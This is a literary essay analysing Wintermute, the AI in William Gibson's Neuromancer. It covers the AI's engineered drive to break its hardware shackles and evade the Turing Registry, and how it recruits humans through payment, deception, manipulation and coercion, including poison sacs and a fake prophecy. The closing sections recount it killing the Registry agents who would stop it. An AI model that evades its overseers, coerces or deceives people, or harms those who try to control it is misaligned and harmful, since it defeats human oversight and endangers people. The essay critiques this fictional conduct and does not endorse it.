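# Wintermute's engineered drive to escape its limits in Neuromancer

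## Wintermute's goal and the limits placed on it

The plot of *Neuromancer* (1984), William Gibson's first novel, centers on a break-in. Case is a hacker whose former employers crippled his nervous system. An ex-soldier called Armitage restores his ability to hack in return for one job. Case works in cyberspace, or the matrix, a shared visual representation of the world's computer data that hackers enter through a neural link. Molly, a hired fighter with blades under her fingernails, works alongside him. The target belongs to Tessier-Ashpool, a family that runs itself as a corporation and lives in the Villa Straylight, a sealed-off house at the tip of an orbital resort called Freeside. In chapter 5 the Finn, a dealer in stolen software, works out that Wintermute, an artificial intelligence in Berne, is behind Armitage. Tessier-Ashpool owns Wintermute, so the crew's client belongs to the family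 they are about to rob.

Wintermute wants to merge with a second AI owned by the family, which is housed in Rio de Janeiro and gives its name in chapter 21 as Neuromancer. Wintermute cannot bring about the merger alone, and most of what it does to people in the book follows from this goal and this limit.

### A compulsion it cannot explain

Wintermute explains itself in pieces, nearly always through a borrowed persona. In chapter 9 it speaks to Case as Julius Deane, an importer Case knew in Japan, and tells him he is confusing the mainframe in Berne with the entity he is dealing with. That entity is one part of something larger that does not exist yet. Wintermute suggests that talking to it is like talking to a small part of the left brain of a man whose lobes have been severed.

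In chapter 17, Case asks Wintermute, which has taken on the Finn's looks and voice, what will happen to everyone once the job is done. Wintermute replies that salmon have to swim upstream and that it is under a compulsion too, "And I don't know why." It has thought about this a great deal, and says its speculations would take a couple of Case's lifetimes to explain. It can tell him only that if the run succeeds, it will become part of something much bigger.

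Wintermute knows that it wants to merge with Neuromancer, but it does not know why. In practice it pursues the merger for its own sake, though the merger is arguably also a means to greater intelligence.

Case arrives at an explanation only in chapter 24, when the job is over. He thinks Marie-France Tessier, the dead wife of the family's founder, "must have built something into Wintermute" that drove it to free itself and unite with its twin. This is an inference, and nobody in the book confirms it. Case bases it on what he has heard and on a single glimpse, during the final run, of the structure of information she had developed inside the family's computers.

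Still, good supporting testimony makes Marie-France the likely author of the drive, though it does not show that she specified a merger, or when, or in what terms. Her daughter 3Jane, the only family member awake in the villa apart from 3Jane's father, tells Molly in chapter 19 that Marie-France commissioned both AIs. 3Jane grew up hearing voices in the corporate computers and took them for ghosts. She now suspects that the voices came from capacities her mother had ordered built into the original software, and says her mother could be extremely secretive. She also describes the thing manipulating Molly as a sort of subprogram of the Berne machine, which fits Wintermute's distinction between mainframe and entity. In chapter 21, Neuromancer credits Marie-France with preparing the road it stands on.

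Marie-France, 3Jane's mother, wanted the Tessier-Ashpools to live in symbiosis with the AIs. 3Jane first says that the AIs would make the firm's decisions for the family, then corrects this to the family's *conscious* decisions. The family would be immortal in the way a hive is, with each member a unit of a larger whole. In chapter 18, 3Jane says this life would involve very little individual consciousness. Her mother regarded the evolution of the forebrain as a sort of sidestep, and members of the clan would have to endure self-awareness only on special occasions. LitCharts' *Chapter 19*, part of an online study guide to the novel, calls this "a kind of transhumanist fantasy". The label fits the technology but suits Marie-France's aim less well, since transhumanists usually hope to enlarge the individual mind and she hoped to be mostly rid of it.

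Marie-France's husband, Ashpool, would not accept her plans and strangled her. LitCharts attributes 3Jane's knowledge of the murder to her conversations with Wintermute, but in the novel she has watched a recording of it, because the family's computers record everything. Ashpool tried to put off death by having himself frozen for decades at a time, waking only for short intervals. Marie-France had refused to live this way, which Case describes in chapter 24 as "a series of warm blinks strung along a chain of winter".

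Her death left the design half finished. According to 3Jane, the family then lost all direction and turned inward. In chapter 15, Molly relays a similar complaint from Wintermute, that it could have got out long ago if the Tessier-Ashpools had become what they set out to become. A family that had merged its decisions with the AIs would presumably have had no reason to keep them apart. Instead, Wintermute was left with a handful of frozen or quarrelling heirs, and its compulsion continued after the death of the person who could have satisfied it.

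### What each limit prevents

Wintermute's most immediate limit is physical. In chapter 10 Case discusses the job with the Dixie Flatline, a construct of the late McCoy Pauley, a famous hacker whose recorded personality now runs as software. The Flatline guesses that Case has been hired to cut "the hard-wired shackles that keep this baby from getting any smarter". Later chapters confirm this. In chapter 15 Case learns of a manual override on the hardwiring, and on the last run, in chapter 23, Wintermute directs him to the lock that screens it, underneath a group of data towers in the family's system.

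The shackles limit Wintermute's intelligence and its link to its twin, but they do very little to restrict its conduct. It can still lie, spend money, imitate voices, open electronic locks and kill people with gardening equipment. Case seems to notice this in chapter 15, when he mentions the hardwiring that keeps Wintermute under control and then questions how much it really is under control.

The Turing Registry backs up the hardware limits. This international body registers AIs and destroys any that try to make themselves smarter. The Flatline says it would respond within a nanosecond and that every AI ever built has "an electro-magnetic shotgun wired to its forehead". Earlier, in Istanbul, Case tells Molly that the bright AIs are as smart as the Registry is willing to let them get (chapter 7). Because the threat rules out any open attempt at self-improvement, Wintermute arranges a concealed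 one that other people carry out.

The Registry's agents know about this gap and try to close it by going after the people involved. Three of them arrest Case for conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence and want him to give evidence at the AI's trial in Geneva (chapters 12 and 13). Despite the talk of nanoseconds, the Registry traced the plot through patent filings, travel records and a stock-taking at a company the crew had burgled. The back-alley clinic that repaired Case's nerves had applied for seven basic patents based on the procedure, and its owner ended up controlling three medical research consortiums. One of the agents thinks this may have been Wintermute's first mistake. The shotgun never goes off, possibly because Wintermute never does what would trigger it.

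Ownership also restrains Wintermute, though less overtly. Wintermute has limited Swiss citizenship, but Tessier-Ashpool owns its mainframe and basic software. The Flatline finds this very funny and compares it to owning Case's brain and everything Case knows while Case's thoughts have Swiss citizenship. "Lotsa luck, AI," he says. Gibson does not spell out the law, but whatever rights the citizenship carries, Wintermute clearly has no standing to order a change to its own machine, and everything that would have to change is inside a building someone else owns.

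Those doors are a serious obstacle for Wintermute. It can operate anything connected to a network it reaches, and over the years it has gained free access to the villa's security and custodial systems. It can suppress alarms there, but it cannot override the basic gate program to let Molly in (chapter 16), so a member of the family has to do it. Inside, the Tessier-Ashpools have filled the villa with antiques, including mechanical locks that cannot be opened electronically. In chapter 15, Case realizes that such a lock is a real problem for an AI, which needs a drone or a person to deal with it. Wintermute has complained to Molly about the family's fondness for nineteenth-century fittings.

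Ownership does help Wintermute in one way, by giving it a rich firm to hide inside, where money moves through so many private arrangements that one more goes unnoticed. In chapter 16, the Flatline says that every important member of the family has riddled the company's data banks with personal scams and exceptions, and he compares the result to a failing immune system.

### The word it is built not to know

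The strangest restraint is the password, which someone must speak to a jewelled mechanical head, a ceremonial computer terminal in a locked room at the centre of the villa. In chapter 14, Wintermute shows Case a simulation of the head and tells him that the right word must be spoken just as he and the Flatline break through the family's ICE, the defensive software that guards its data. Otherwise, it makes no difference how far in they get.

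When Case asks what the word is, Wintermute does not know. It tells him that it cannot know, and that this inability more or less defines it. Even if Case learned the word and said it aloud, Wintermute still would not know it, because the block is built into its hardware.

Wintermute cannot know the word that would free it, and this restricts it more than an ordinary password would. It can search the world's data, listen in on phones and sort through a man's memories, so it would find most passwords sooner or later. Here searching is useless, and so are eavesdropping and bribery if they only deliver the word to Wintermute. It probably cannot use its own machines as messengers either, because a drone would have to get the word from somewhere, and any word that passed through Wintermute on the way would be lost. Gibson never mentions a drone, but the rule as Wintermute states it seems to exclude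 one. Someone with a mind that Wintermute does not run has to learn the word and bring it.

Only 3Jane knows the code. In chapter 19, she tells Molly that she learned it as a child, possibly in a dream or from the thousand hours of her mother's diaries. She is reluctant to give it up because she would then have to deal with the Turing Registry, and because she finds ghosts capricious.

The password and the family's ownership present Wintermute with a single problem. The password belongs to an owner, who lives in the family's house, behind a gate that only an owner can open and a door with a mechanical lock. Wintermute therefore needs one person to get inside, another whom 3Jane will find interesting enough to invite, and 3Jane herself to say the word at the end. It also needs outside help to get through the ICE. The Flatline observes in chapter 14 that Tessier-Ashpool's two AIs generate that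 ICE themselves, so Wintermute is helping to maintain the barrier it wants removed, with no evident way to stop. It buys a Chinese military icebreaker, a program for breaking through ICE, and has Case and the Flatline use it against the defences it helps generate.

Gibson never tells the reader the password. When 3Jane gives it in chapter 23, Case perceives three high notes and then "A true name." Neuromancer has already told him that to call up a demon you must learn its name. During the last run, Wintermute says that it cannot know its twin's name, in the same terms it used for the password. The natural reading is that the password is Neuromancer's true name, or stands for it, and that the block keeps Wintermute from addressing the one thing it is driven to reach, though the text doesn't confirm this.

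No one in the novel says who installed the block, either. If Marie-France did, she gave Wintermute the drive to escape its limits but left her children able to refuse it. She imagined a family whose members would hardly have had separate wills, so their power to refuse would have been a formality. The family didn't turn out that way, and Wintermute could get what it wanted only by winning over 3Jane, a bored and suspicious young woman who had every reason to say no.

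### Two halves with different talents

In chapter 24, Case describes Wintermute as the hive mind and decision maker, the half that brought about change in the outside world, and Neuromancer as personality and immortality.

Wintermute openly admits what it lacks. The faces it borrows annoy Case, who thinks they are a trick to make him feel at home. In chapter 18, Wintermute tells him they are not a trick, and that it needs them to talk at all because it does not have much of what he would call a personality. According to a fuller explanation Molly has heard (chapter 17), it uses the profiles of real people as valves, to gear itself down to a level humans can follow. Wintermute also denies that it reads minds. In chapter 14, it explains that it can access Case's memory, but that his memory is not the same as his mind.

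Neuromancer, unlike its brother Wintermute, creates its own personality. It tells Case this in chapter 23, where it appears as a thin, cheerful boy: "Personality is my medium." It can also store other people's personalities. In chapter 22, Case compares it to a giant version of the Flatline, except that the people inside Neuromancer go on having experiences and believe they are alive. The Flatline is a read-only recording who forgets the conversation when he is unplugged, as Case discovers in their first minutes together. The boy explains his name as a pun on nerves, romancer and necromancer, and calls himself the dead and their land.

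Vaca (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (22)*, a short essay on the novel, argues that Wintermute can deal only with what is known, that anything gratuitous escapes it, and that it seeks out its twin to overcome this limit without understanding that it has one. The novel gives some support to the claim about the limit itself. In chapter 18, Peter Riviera, the illusionist whom the crew recruits to charm 3Jane, boasts that Wintermute has only statistical profiles of people and cannot account for a gratuitous act. Riviera is vain and talking himself up, but Wintermute concedes something similar when it admits that its projections gave Molly little chance of walking in on Ashpool's suicide. Vaca goes too far in claiming that Wintermute doesn't understand that it has a limit. It compares itself to a severed lobe and explains why it has to borrow faces, so it has a fair idea of what it is missing,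 though it does not understand why it is compelled to seek it.

Whoever designed the pair also seems to have given the compulsion to unite only to Wintermute, the half that could act on it. Case attributes it to Wintermute and says nothing of the kind about Neuromancer, which resists the merger throughout and at one point tries to keep Case permanently on a simulated beach. Neuromancer doesn't explain its reasons at length, but it expects to die of the union, "in one sense", and asks to keep Riviera's eyes, which it finds beautiful, if it is allowed to. It already has what Marie-France wanted for her family, a kind of life after death, and has no obvious need of a partner.

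### Ceasing to exist, and making it up on the way

In chapter 14, Wintermute tells Case what will happen to it if it wins: "I don't exist, after that. I cease." Case says that is okay by him.

Three chapters later, Wintermute gives a different account. Armitage is dead, and Case has realised that the only one left who can remove the poison Armitage put in his blood is Wintermute, which has said it will disappear. He asks who is going to pay him. Wintermute answers that its component parts will still be there afterwards and that he will get what he is owed. As his employer, Wintermute has good reason to reassure him, so this second account deserves some suspicion.

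Events largely bear this out. The merged entity pays the crew, deals with the poison sacs in Case's body and clears the Registry's records. LitCharts' *Chapter 24* finds it "surprisingly willing to make good" on what it owes. When it visits Case in his hotel room, it wears the Finn's face again and begins by telling him that it is no longer Wintermute. Wintermute's debts, its manner and its knowledge of who Case is have still carried over. Whether that counts as survival depends on what one thinks Wintermute was to begin with, and Wintermute was never sure of that itself. In chapter 9 it says "I" and immediately questions whether it has one.

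Wintermute goes ahead with its plan even though it expects to stop existing as a separate being. It protects itself along the way, but fear for its own survival cannot be its ultimate motive.

Wintermute's methods are less fixed than its goal. Speaking as Deane, it tells Case that planning, in the human sense, is not its basic mode. It says it improvises, prefers situations to plans, and has had to work with givens. This seems inconsistent with its own account of spending a very long time assembling a crew. The history of the Chubb key that opens the room with the head is even harder to reconcile with improvisation. According to Molly in chapter 15, Wintermute saw someone lose the key twenty years earlier, got a boy to leave it where it could later be found, killed the boy so that nobody else would know, and waited.

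The two descriptions are compatible because Wintermute has a fixed goal but pursues it with enormous patience, using whatever opportunities turn up. It noticed that the key had been lost and made use of that, but did not cause the loss. It didn't break Armitage either. He was once an officer called Corto, who lost his mind after a disastrous raid on Russia and the official cover-up that followed. Wintermute found him in a French hospital and built a new personality, Armitage, on what was left of him. Wintermute could hardly work any other way, since the last step depends on a word it can never know.

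### Whose move is it?

The Flatline warns Case about this in chapter 10, before Case knows most of it. Case has just received the icebreaker and traced its seller, a Frankfurt company, to a firm in Berne and then, three steps further up the chain of ownership, to Tessier-Ashpool. It seems that either the family is paying for an attack on its own AI or the AI is paying to have itself burned.

"Real motive problem, with an AI," the Flatline tells Case. It isn't human, he says, and you can't get a handle on it. He points out that he isn't human either, but he responds like one. The university course notes *Neuromancer Part 3* explain that the Flatline is a human construct, while the AI is not. The Flatline has some experience with AIs, since one's defences flatlined him in Rio when he was alive (chapter 9).

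Within a minute of warning that nobody can read Wintermute's motive, the Flatline correctly infers that it is trying to remove its shackles. He has no insight into Wintermute's inner life, but he sees that the crew has been hired to break the same limits that the law and the hardware impose. An outsider can often work out what a constrained system is trying to do from the constraints it is pushing against.

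The warning holds up better on why Wintermute wants this and what will follow if it succeeds. Wintermute cannot explain why, and Case has no idea what will follow, even at the climax. When he shouts at 3Jane to give up the word, he can promise her only that something will change. LitCharts' *Chapter 17* credits the Flatline with knowing all along that Wintermute is neither predictable nor reliable. Wintermute is unpredictable, but calling it unreliable is harder to defend, because it keeps its bargain with Case when it no longer needs him.

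The Flatline also cannot see how anyone would tell a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Case had confused the two in chapter 5, when he mistakenly assumed that the firm must be behind Armitage because AIs are not allowed any autonomy. Tessier-Ashpool's ownership adds to the confusion. With its heirs cloned and its founder frozen, outsiders can seldom tell which member of the family is in charge at any given time.

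Neither Ashpool nor 3Jane ordered the run. In chapter 15, Ashpool tells Molly that the computers woke him because something was going on and the family's intelligences had gone mad, and that he had promised to deal with it. 3Jane is withholding the password. This evidence emerges only because Molly breaks into the villa, and the Registry, working from outside, never finds it.

Case also confuses the two AIs, a problem the Flatline does not mention. He twice sees the face of Linda Lee, his murdered girlfriend, first in the artificial stars over Freeside and then on a dead girl in Ashpool's room. The second time, he is certain that Wintermute is toying with him, even though Wintermute has already warned him about its "other lobe" by remarking that one burning bush looks much like another. In chapter 20, he works out that it was Neuromancer.

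If Case is right about Marie-France, the Flatline's distinction between the owner's moves and the AI's own becomes harder to maintain. None of the living Tessier-Ashpools wanted the merger, so in that sense Wintermute was acting for itself. But Marie-France, one of its owners, had built that desire into it decades earlier for her own purposes. Her husband killed her to stop the merger, and Wintermute kept carrying out her instructions without knowing they were hers.

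## How Wintermute recruits people and keeps them working

The people Wintermute needs have no reason of their own to care whether two AIs merge, so it has to find each of them a different reason to work. In most cases it does this before they know it exists. Armitage, the front man it built out of a broken soldier, makes its offers and delivers its threats. In chapter 3, in the part of the novel titled "The Shopping Expedition", Molly mentions that she once saw Armitage's "shopping list", which included equipment for Case and a person, Peter Riviera.

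### Case

Case is twenty-four when Molly collects him. His last employers crippled his nerves with a fungal toxin because he had stolen from them. He has spent the past year in Chiba, a Japanese city whose illegal clinics lead the world in nerve surgery. Within two months he had spent his savings at the clinics and learned that they couldn't repair the damage. He now gets by as a middleman in black-market hormones and stolen data.

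In chapter 2 Armitage tells Case that "our profile" shows him trying to con the street into killing him. Armitage says they built the profile by buying a search on each of Case's aliases and running the results through military software. The model predicts that Case has a month to live at most. According to a separate medical projection, he will need a new pancreas within a year.

The profile matches the Case of chapter 1, who has stopped carrying a weapon, makes reckless deals, and is in part smugly waiting to die. By telling Case the forecast, Armitage leaves him in no state to bargain. When Case asks for the terms, Armitage says only that they are not very different from what Case is used to. Gibson shows no fuller explanation before the operation, and Case is at the clinic by the next afternoon.

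The surgeons repair Case's nerves, change his blood, patch his liver and give him a new pancreas. When he takes out an amphetamine pill in a bar, Molly tells him that Armitage had the pancreas and liver patches designed so that he can no longer get high on amphetamine or cocaine. He swallows the pill anyway, and it has no effect. In chapter 3, Armitage says the new pancreas has freed Case from a dangerous dependency. Case replies that he was enjoying it, and Armitage tells him that's good, because he has a new one.

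Case now depends on Armitage because fifteen sacs are slowly dissolving on the linings of his main arteries. They contain the same mycotoxin that crippled him before. If Case finishes the job, Armitage will inject an enzyme that detaches the sacs without opening them, and Case will then need another change of blood. Otherwise the sacs will dissolve and leave him crippled again, as he was when Armitage found him.

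Armitage is threatening to take cyberspace away from Case again, which suits Case's profile much better than a death threat would. Case was already arranging his own death and had very little that anyone could threaten to take, so Wintermute first had to give him something back. Armitage ends the conversation by telling Case that it will be like Christmas morning and sending him to the freight elevator to collect a new cyberspace deck and a top-of-the-range computer.

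Case has no good way to test the threat. Molly, who hadn't known about the sacs, says they would be too subtle to show up on a scan. When he asks whether she thinks they are real, she answers, "Maybe, maybe not. Works either way." She pays the Finn to check them both for implants, and he finds no bugs or bombs in Case but laughs off her question about biological ones. In chapter 7 Armitage remarks that the sacs are starting to wear and that Case doesn't know how much.

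Wintermute talks about the sacs as real. In chapter 17, after Armitage's death, it tells Case that it gave Armitage the enzyme, or at least told him what to use. It could presumably name the enzyme then, but it says it would be better to let the deal stand, and Case goes on working. Until this point, a reader could have blamed Armitage for the cruelty of the arrangement.

*Something Bigger*, an undated essay on the novel's AIs, calls the hold on Case emotional blackmail and says it leaves him in "what amounts to unconditional servitude". Blackmail seems right, but the essay traces it to the offer of a cure, which loses most of its force once Case is well. The toxin sacs keep him under pressure after that. *Wintermute, Neuromancer and Manipulation* (2015), a short post on a Vanderbilt University blog, describes Armitage as manipulating Case through his weakness. This fits their first meeting,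 when Armitage reads out the forecast of Case's death, but the sacs threaten Case with a specific harm if he misses a deadline, which is coercion.

"Unconditional" is also too strong, because Case often misbehaves. In chapter 10, left alone for two hours, he finds a drug called betaphenethylamine that his new pancreas doesn't block. In chapter 11 he has the Flatline break into his hotel's systems to find Molly, and Wintermute appears in the glass wall of his balcony to complain that this is "outside the profile". In chapter 14 he suggests giving up the job. Nobody reminds him of the poison, but the Flatline asks if he wants to see what their Chinese attack program can do, and Case looks at the ICE in front of him and starts the run.

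On an ordinary day, Case works because he loves the work. While he plans the first burglary, in chapter 4, he forgets to eat and resents having to leave the deck to use the toilet. The poison matters more when somebody interferes with the job. In chapter 13 Michèle, one of the three Turing Registry agents who arrest him, asks what he would want in return for helping Wintermute free itself and grow. The poison sacs would be a good answer, but he never mentions them, though he thinks about them while he gets dressed to leave with the agents. For Case, being arrested is much the same as failing, since he gets the enzyme only if he finishes the job.

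Wintermute at first hides both its existence and the target from Case. In chapter 10 Case lies awake wondering whether Wintermute also ordered Julius Deane, the importer, to kill his girlfriend, Linda Lee. Somebody killed her shortly before Case left Chiba, and Molly's inquiries pointed to Deane. Wintermute denies ordering the killing in the next chapter. Her death made Case easier to take away, but the novel offers no evidence against the denial.

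In chapter 24 he spends most of his pay on a new pancreas and liver.

### Molly

Wintermute seems to need very little to keep Molly working. She has worked for Armitage for a couple of months when she meets Case, and the novel skips her recruitment. In chapter 3, Case asks her twice what Armitage has on her. She first answers, "Professional pride, baby, that's all." The second time, she says she is easy to recruit because people who are good at something are what they do, and that Case has to hack just as she has to fight. Armitage also pays her, though Gibson never gives a figure. She could be keeping something from Case, but nothing later in the book points to a threat against her.

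Molly doesn't know whom she is working for, and it bothers her. She pays the Panther Moderns, a gang of young mercenaries and pranksters, to find out who is running Armitage. When she gets the answer in chapter 5, she could reasonably walk away, but she gets more interested instead. In chapter 7, beside a pond in Istanbul, she kicks a pebble into the water and tells Case that they are out where the ripples are too broad for them to see the rock that made them. She wants to know why all this is happening, and she wants Case to go and ask Wintermute.

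Wintermute eventually talks to Molly directly. In chapter 11 it briefs her on the villa over a small monitor in a cubicle she has rented in a Freeside brothel. It also tells her things she doesn't need for the job, including the story of Marie-France and the murder of the boy who hid the Chubb key. By chapter 17 she still can't work out why. The text gives little support for any explanation, but candour is a sensible thing to offer someone who resents being kept in the dark. Wintermute also tries to make her hate Riviera, and she goes after him even though she notices the manipulation.

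### Riviera

Peter Riviera has implants that let him project whatever he imagines as a hologram. The crew find him performing in Istanbul in chapter 7. According to his file, he is "a kind of compulsive Judas" who can get sexual satisfaction only from someone he is betraying. He has handed eighteen women over to the Turkish secret police in three years. Molly says that if he found a woman he really wanted, he made sure she became political first. By the file's estimate, his type occurs about once in a couple of million people.

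Wintermute wants Riviera, despite a file that would put off most employers, because 3Jane has to invite someone into the villa and his cruelty is likely to interest her. Molly works this out in chapter 17 as she passes holograms he has made, including a scene from his childhood in the ruins of Bonn. She decides that 3Jane is too jaded to open the back door to an ordinary thief. Riviera's file also makes it fairly clear that he will turn on the people he works with, as he does in chapter 18.

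Riviera has no say in joining. Armitage bribes a secret policeman named Terzibashjian, who arranges for the police to take an interest in Riviera's shows until the hotel hosting them gets nervous. Molly then brings Riviera down with a drugged dart in an alley, the Finn examines his implants, and Armitage pressures him into joining the team, though Gibson doesn't say how. The next day Riviera is browsing in a hotel gift shop as if nothing had happened.

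After that, drugs keep Riviera working. He injects a mixture of cocaine and meperidine, an opioid painkiller, and according to Molly he can't work without it. She fetches his belongings from his apartment and stocks up from his usual dealer. In chapter 10 he runs out, and when she asks what would happen if she refused him more, Armitage tells her to hand it over. Wintermute has spent heavily to stop Case from getting high but keeps Riviera supplied, and both arrangements make the men depend on Armitage for what they most want.

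### The Flatline

McCoy Pauley never agreed to work for anyone after his death. While he was alive, Sense/Net paid him a great deal to record his personality. The company makes entertainment for simstim, a technology that feeds one person's sensory experience to another, and it keeps the recording, called a construct, in a library vault. Wintermute has the construct stolen. Case spends nine days getting through the company's ICE, and Molly breaks her leg collecting the construct. As a diversion, the Panther Moderns convince the police that religious terrorists have put a drug that causes homicidal psychosis into the building's ventilation. Fourteen people die in the panic, by the Registry's count (chapter 13).

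In chapter 5 Case switches on the Flatline construct, explains that they are going to break into a database in London, and asks if he is game. The Flatline, who has no choice, replies, "You gonna tell me I got a choice, boy?"

The Flatline, a recording of a dead man, doesn't say what he wants for his work until chapter 8, when he asks Case to erase him once the job is over. He says that what bothers him about being dead is that nothing bothers him, and he compares this to a fellow prisoner in Siberia who lay awake because his amputated thumb itched. In chapter 17 he asks Wintermute about his reward, and it replies, "You'll get yours." This is hardly a bargain, since he has no way to withhold his work. In the same conversation, Wintermute remarks that everything would be simple if people were all like the Flatline, who always does what it expects.

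The Registry's agents intend to destroy the Flatline construct with a pulse weapon, which would give him the erasure he wants. It is doubtful that Wintermute ever does the same. In the novel's closing lines, well after the job is over, Case hears "the laugh that wasn't laughter" nearby in cyberspace, and the Flatline is the only character who has laughed like that.

### The voice in Zion

Five workers who refused to go back to Earth founded Zion, an orbital settlement. Its people are Rastafarians who constantly play dub, a bass-heavy music they piece together from huge libraries of recorded pop. Molly tells Case that the music is worship for them, and a sense of community.

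In chapter 8, about thirty hours before the crew arrive, a voice they call "Winter Mute", in two words, speaks to the two surviving Founders over one of the many frequencies they monitor and plays them "a mighty dub". It tells them to help Molly and Case, who will serve as a tool of the Final Days, and to send the pilot Maelcum to Freeside with them in his tug.

Case tells the elders that the voice is an AI that probably went through their data banks and made up whatever it thought they would like. If he is right, Wintermute worked out from their records what would move them, much as it did with him. The elders don't seem surprised, and one answers that Babylon, their name for the corrupt world outside, is the mother of many demons. Much of the message is true in its way, since Wintermute has given them its real name and Molly may well bring ruin on a rich and rotten house, but Wintermute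 deceives the elders by letting them take the voice for prophecy.

The Founders only partly accept the voice as prophecy. One says that if these are the Final Days, they must expect false prophets. The other adds, "Measure twice, cut once." They send Maelcum as the voice asked, but they also send a second pilot, Aerol, in another ship to watch over Maelcum's tug. Zion also has a business reason to tolerate the crew, who are renting space there.

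### The money and the seven patents

Molly notices in chapter 2 that Armitage has a lot of money, that he never had it before, and that he keeps getting more. Gibson says very little about where it comes from. In chapter 16 Case remembers Armitage as having "bartered data for capital", which would make sense for an AI that can sort vast amounts of information, but the novel never shows a sale.

The money pays for the Moderns, Terzibashjian, the Finn's technical work and most of the equipment. Armitage also has a temporary arrangement with the Yakuza, the Japanese crime syndicate, that stops Deane from finding out anything about him. Paid helpers are a risk because somebody else can pay them too. The Moderns take three thick bundles of Armitage's cash for the Sense/Net raid, then sell Molly the name of his backer and the entry codes to one of his databases.

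Wintermute probably arranged to get its main weapon, a Chinese icebreaker called Kuang Grade Mark Eleven, just before it recruited Case to use it. Armitage had taken Molly to Macau and crossed the border alone into Zhongshan, in mainland China, and by the next day she was following Case around Chiba (chapter 6). Case remembers this trip in chapter 10, when a courier on a yacht delivers the icebreaker. He needs only a few queries to trace its seller, Bockris Systems of Frankfurt, through a chain of companies to Tessier-Ashpool, so the chain does little to hide the buyer from the crew.

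Wintermute pays the clinic for Case's operation with the program that tells the surgeons how to repair his nerves. Molly thinks the program puts them three years ahead of their competitors. She points out in chapter 3 that Wintermute could have hired twenty world-class hackers for the program's market price, and that Case was good, "but not that good". The novel never fully explains why Wintermute chose him. One likely reason is that healthy hackers would have had other offers, and Armitage would have had no cure to hold over them.

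A program costs nothing to copy, and the clinic couldn't have done the operation without it, so the trade must have looked good. But the clinic's owner had a strong motive to exploit what he had learned, and he applied for the seven patents. Michèle tells Case that a back-alley surgeon's sudden control of major research companies "reverses the usual order of things". A cash payment would have been much easier to overlook. Wintermute had modelled Case in detail, but it apparently gave little thought to what an ambitious surgeon would do with a three-year lead.

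The agents traced Case from Chiba to the Sprawl, the giant city that covers the American east coast, and lost him there. They caught up with him as he was leaving for Istanbul. Roland, another of the agents, says their work in Istanbul was very easy because Molly had alienated Armitage's contact in the secret police, Terzibashjian. She had threatened him with a gun over breakfast. That night he lost most of a finger during the attempt to capture Riviera, and she called him an asshole and promised to kill him if they met again. Armitage had paid Terzibashjian for his help, but after that Terzibashjian had little reason to keep quiet.

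### Who could have refused

The table sorts the methods Wintermute uses on each person. Payment here means an exchange the person knows about, and deception means deliberately causing a false belief. Manipulation means working on someone's needs, feelings or weak points instead of giving them reasons. Coercion means getting someone to comply by threatening harm.

| Person | Lever | Kind |
|---|---|---|
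| Case | Telling him he has a month to live | Manipulation |
| Case | Nerve repair, equipment and money | Payment |
| Case | Saying nothing about the drug-blocking organs or the sacs until after surgery | Deception |
| Case | Fifteen dissolving toxin sacs | Coercion |
| Molly | Wages, and work she takes pride in | Payment |
| Molly | Stirring up her hatred of Riviera | Manipulation |
| Riviera | Capture, followed by Armitage's pressure | Coercion |
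| Riviera | A steady supply of drugs | Payment, with an implied threat to stop |
| Riviera | An assignment that suits his compulsion to betray | Manipulation |
| The Flatline | A vague promise of a payoff, which he takes to mean erasure | Payment, possibly never made |
| The Zion elders | Rent | Payment |
| The Zion elders | Dub and prophecy | Deception and manipulation |

As far as the novel shows, Molly and the elders could have refused. Case was free to turn down the operation, though Armitage had good reason to think he wouldn't. Once it had restored his ability to enter cyberspace, he could refuse only by giving that ability up again. Riviera was a captive when he heard the offer, and the Flatline is software running on someone else's machine.

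The Founders eventually refuse. In chapter 16 the personality Wintermute built for Armitage gives way. He thinks he is Corto again, escaping from the raid on Russia, and orders Maelcum to set course for Finland. The Founders decide that the voice was a false prophet. They tell both pilots to come home. Wintermute still needs the tug, but its prophecy no longer persuades the Founders.

Maelcum offers to take Case with him. Case thinks of the toxin sacs and of Molly, who is climbing a shaft inside the villa. He has been feeling the pain in her injured leg over a simstim link. He curses Armitage and Wintermute and says he is staying. Maelcum then stays too, against the Founders' instructions, because "we mus' move by Jah love, each one". Two chapters later Wintermute, which by then has no hold over Maelcum, sends him into the villa with Case to serve as the muscle.

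## The killings, the setbacks and the merger

The three Turing agents who arrest Case at the end of chapter 12 have been around his hotel since the day he arrived. He took them for rich French teenagers, and only their wrinkled knuckles show that they are older. They are waiting in his room with a pistol when he comes in at dawn, sick from a night on a drug his new pancreas doesn't block. Case asks whether they have jurisdiction in Freeside, and Roland, one of the agents, answers that their treaties allow them much flexibility and that they create more when they need it. Michèle, another agent, says he will come with them to Geneva and testify, or they will kill him on the spot.

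Michèle also accuses Case of betraying his species. "For thousands of years men dreamed of pacts with demons," she says, and only now are such pacts possible. Case replies that he is getting dressed. Nobody in the novel really answers her, and other characters use the same comparison. Ashpool calls Wintermute a lord of hell in chapter 15, and Neuromancer says in chapter 21 that men once dreamed of calling up demons and that this is now real in another way. But Michèle assumes that Case agreed to the terms, when he learned about the poison in his arteries only after the surgeons had finished.

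The agents walk Case through the hotel's roof garden and onto an iron bridge over Desiderata, one of Freeside's main streets. A small pilotless aircraft painted like a butterfly comes down on them, and its propeller cuts off the top of the skull of Pierre, the third agent. Michèle, on her back, tries to shoot it down. The aircraft hits the railing, cartwheels and sweeps her off the bridge. Roland chases Case towards the trees, where a crab-shaped gardening robot drops from the branches onto Roland.

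Gibson shows the reader both kinds of machine the night before, while Case wanders around Freeside. The aircraft is on a security patrol and the robot tends a park. Neither looks like a weapon, and the agents have no particular reason to watch the sky or the trees.

In chapter 14 Case accuses Wintermute of the killings. Wintermute, wearing the Finn's face, shrugs and says it had to. It doesn't see why Case should care, since "they woulda offed you and never thought twice". Michèle had threatened to shoot Case, but only if he refused to go, and he was going. The agents endangered the run, so Wintermute killed them to keep its hacker, then presented the killings to him as a favour. Three chapters later it gives the same excuse, in almost the same words, for killing Armitage. After his breakdown Armitage tried to escape in a lifeboat, and Wintermute let it launch with the hatch open.

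Wintermute may have killed other agents too. The three agents tell Case that Armitage is already in custody, but within hours Armitage is on a yacht, ordering the run to start. Case assumes Wintermute "took care of" Armitage's captors. Armitage only stares at him, and Gibson never explains how Armitage got away.

The Flatline points out that the Registry has plenty more people and will soon be there in force. But Wintermute doesn't need long. Case launches the icebreaker at about half past two that afternoon, and it should be through the family's ICE by half past eight. Wintermute controls enough of Freeside's locks that it could perhaps have shut the agents in somewhere for six hours, but Gibson doesn't show it considering anything milder than killing them.

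### The boy who hid the key

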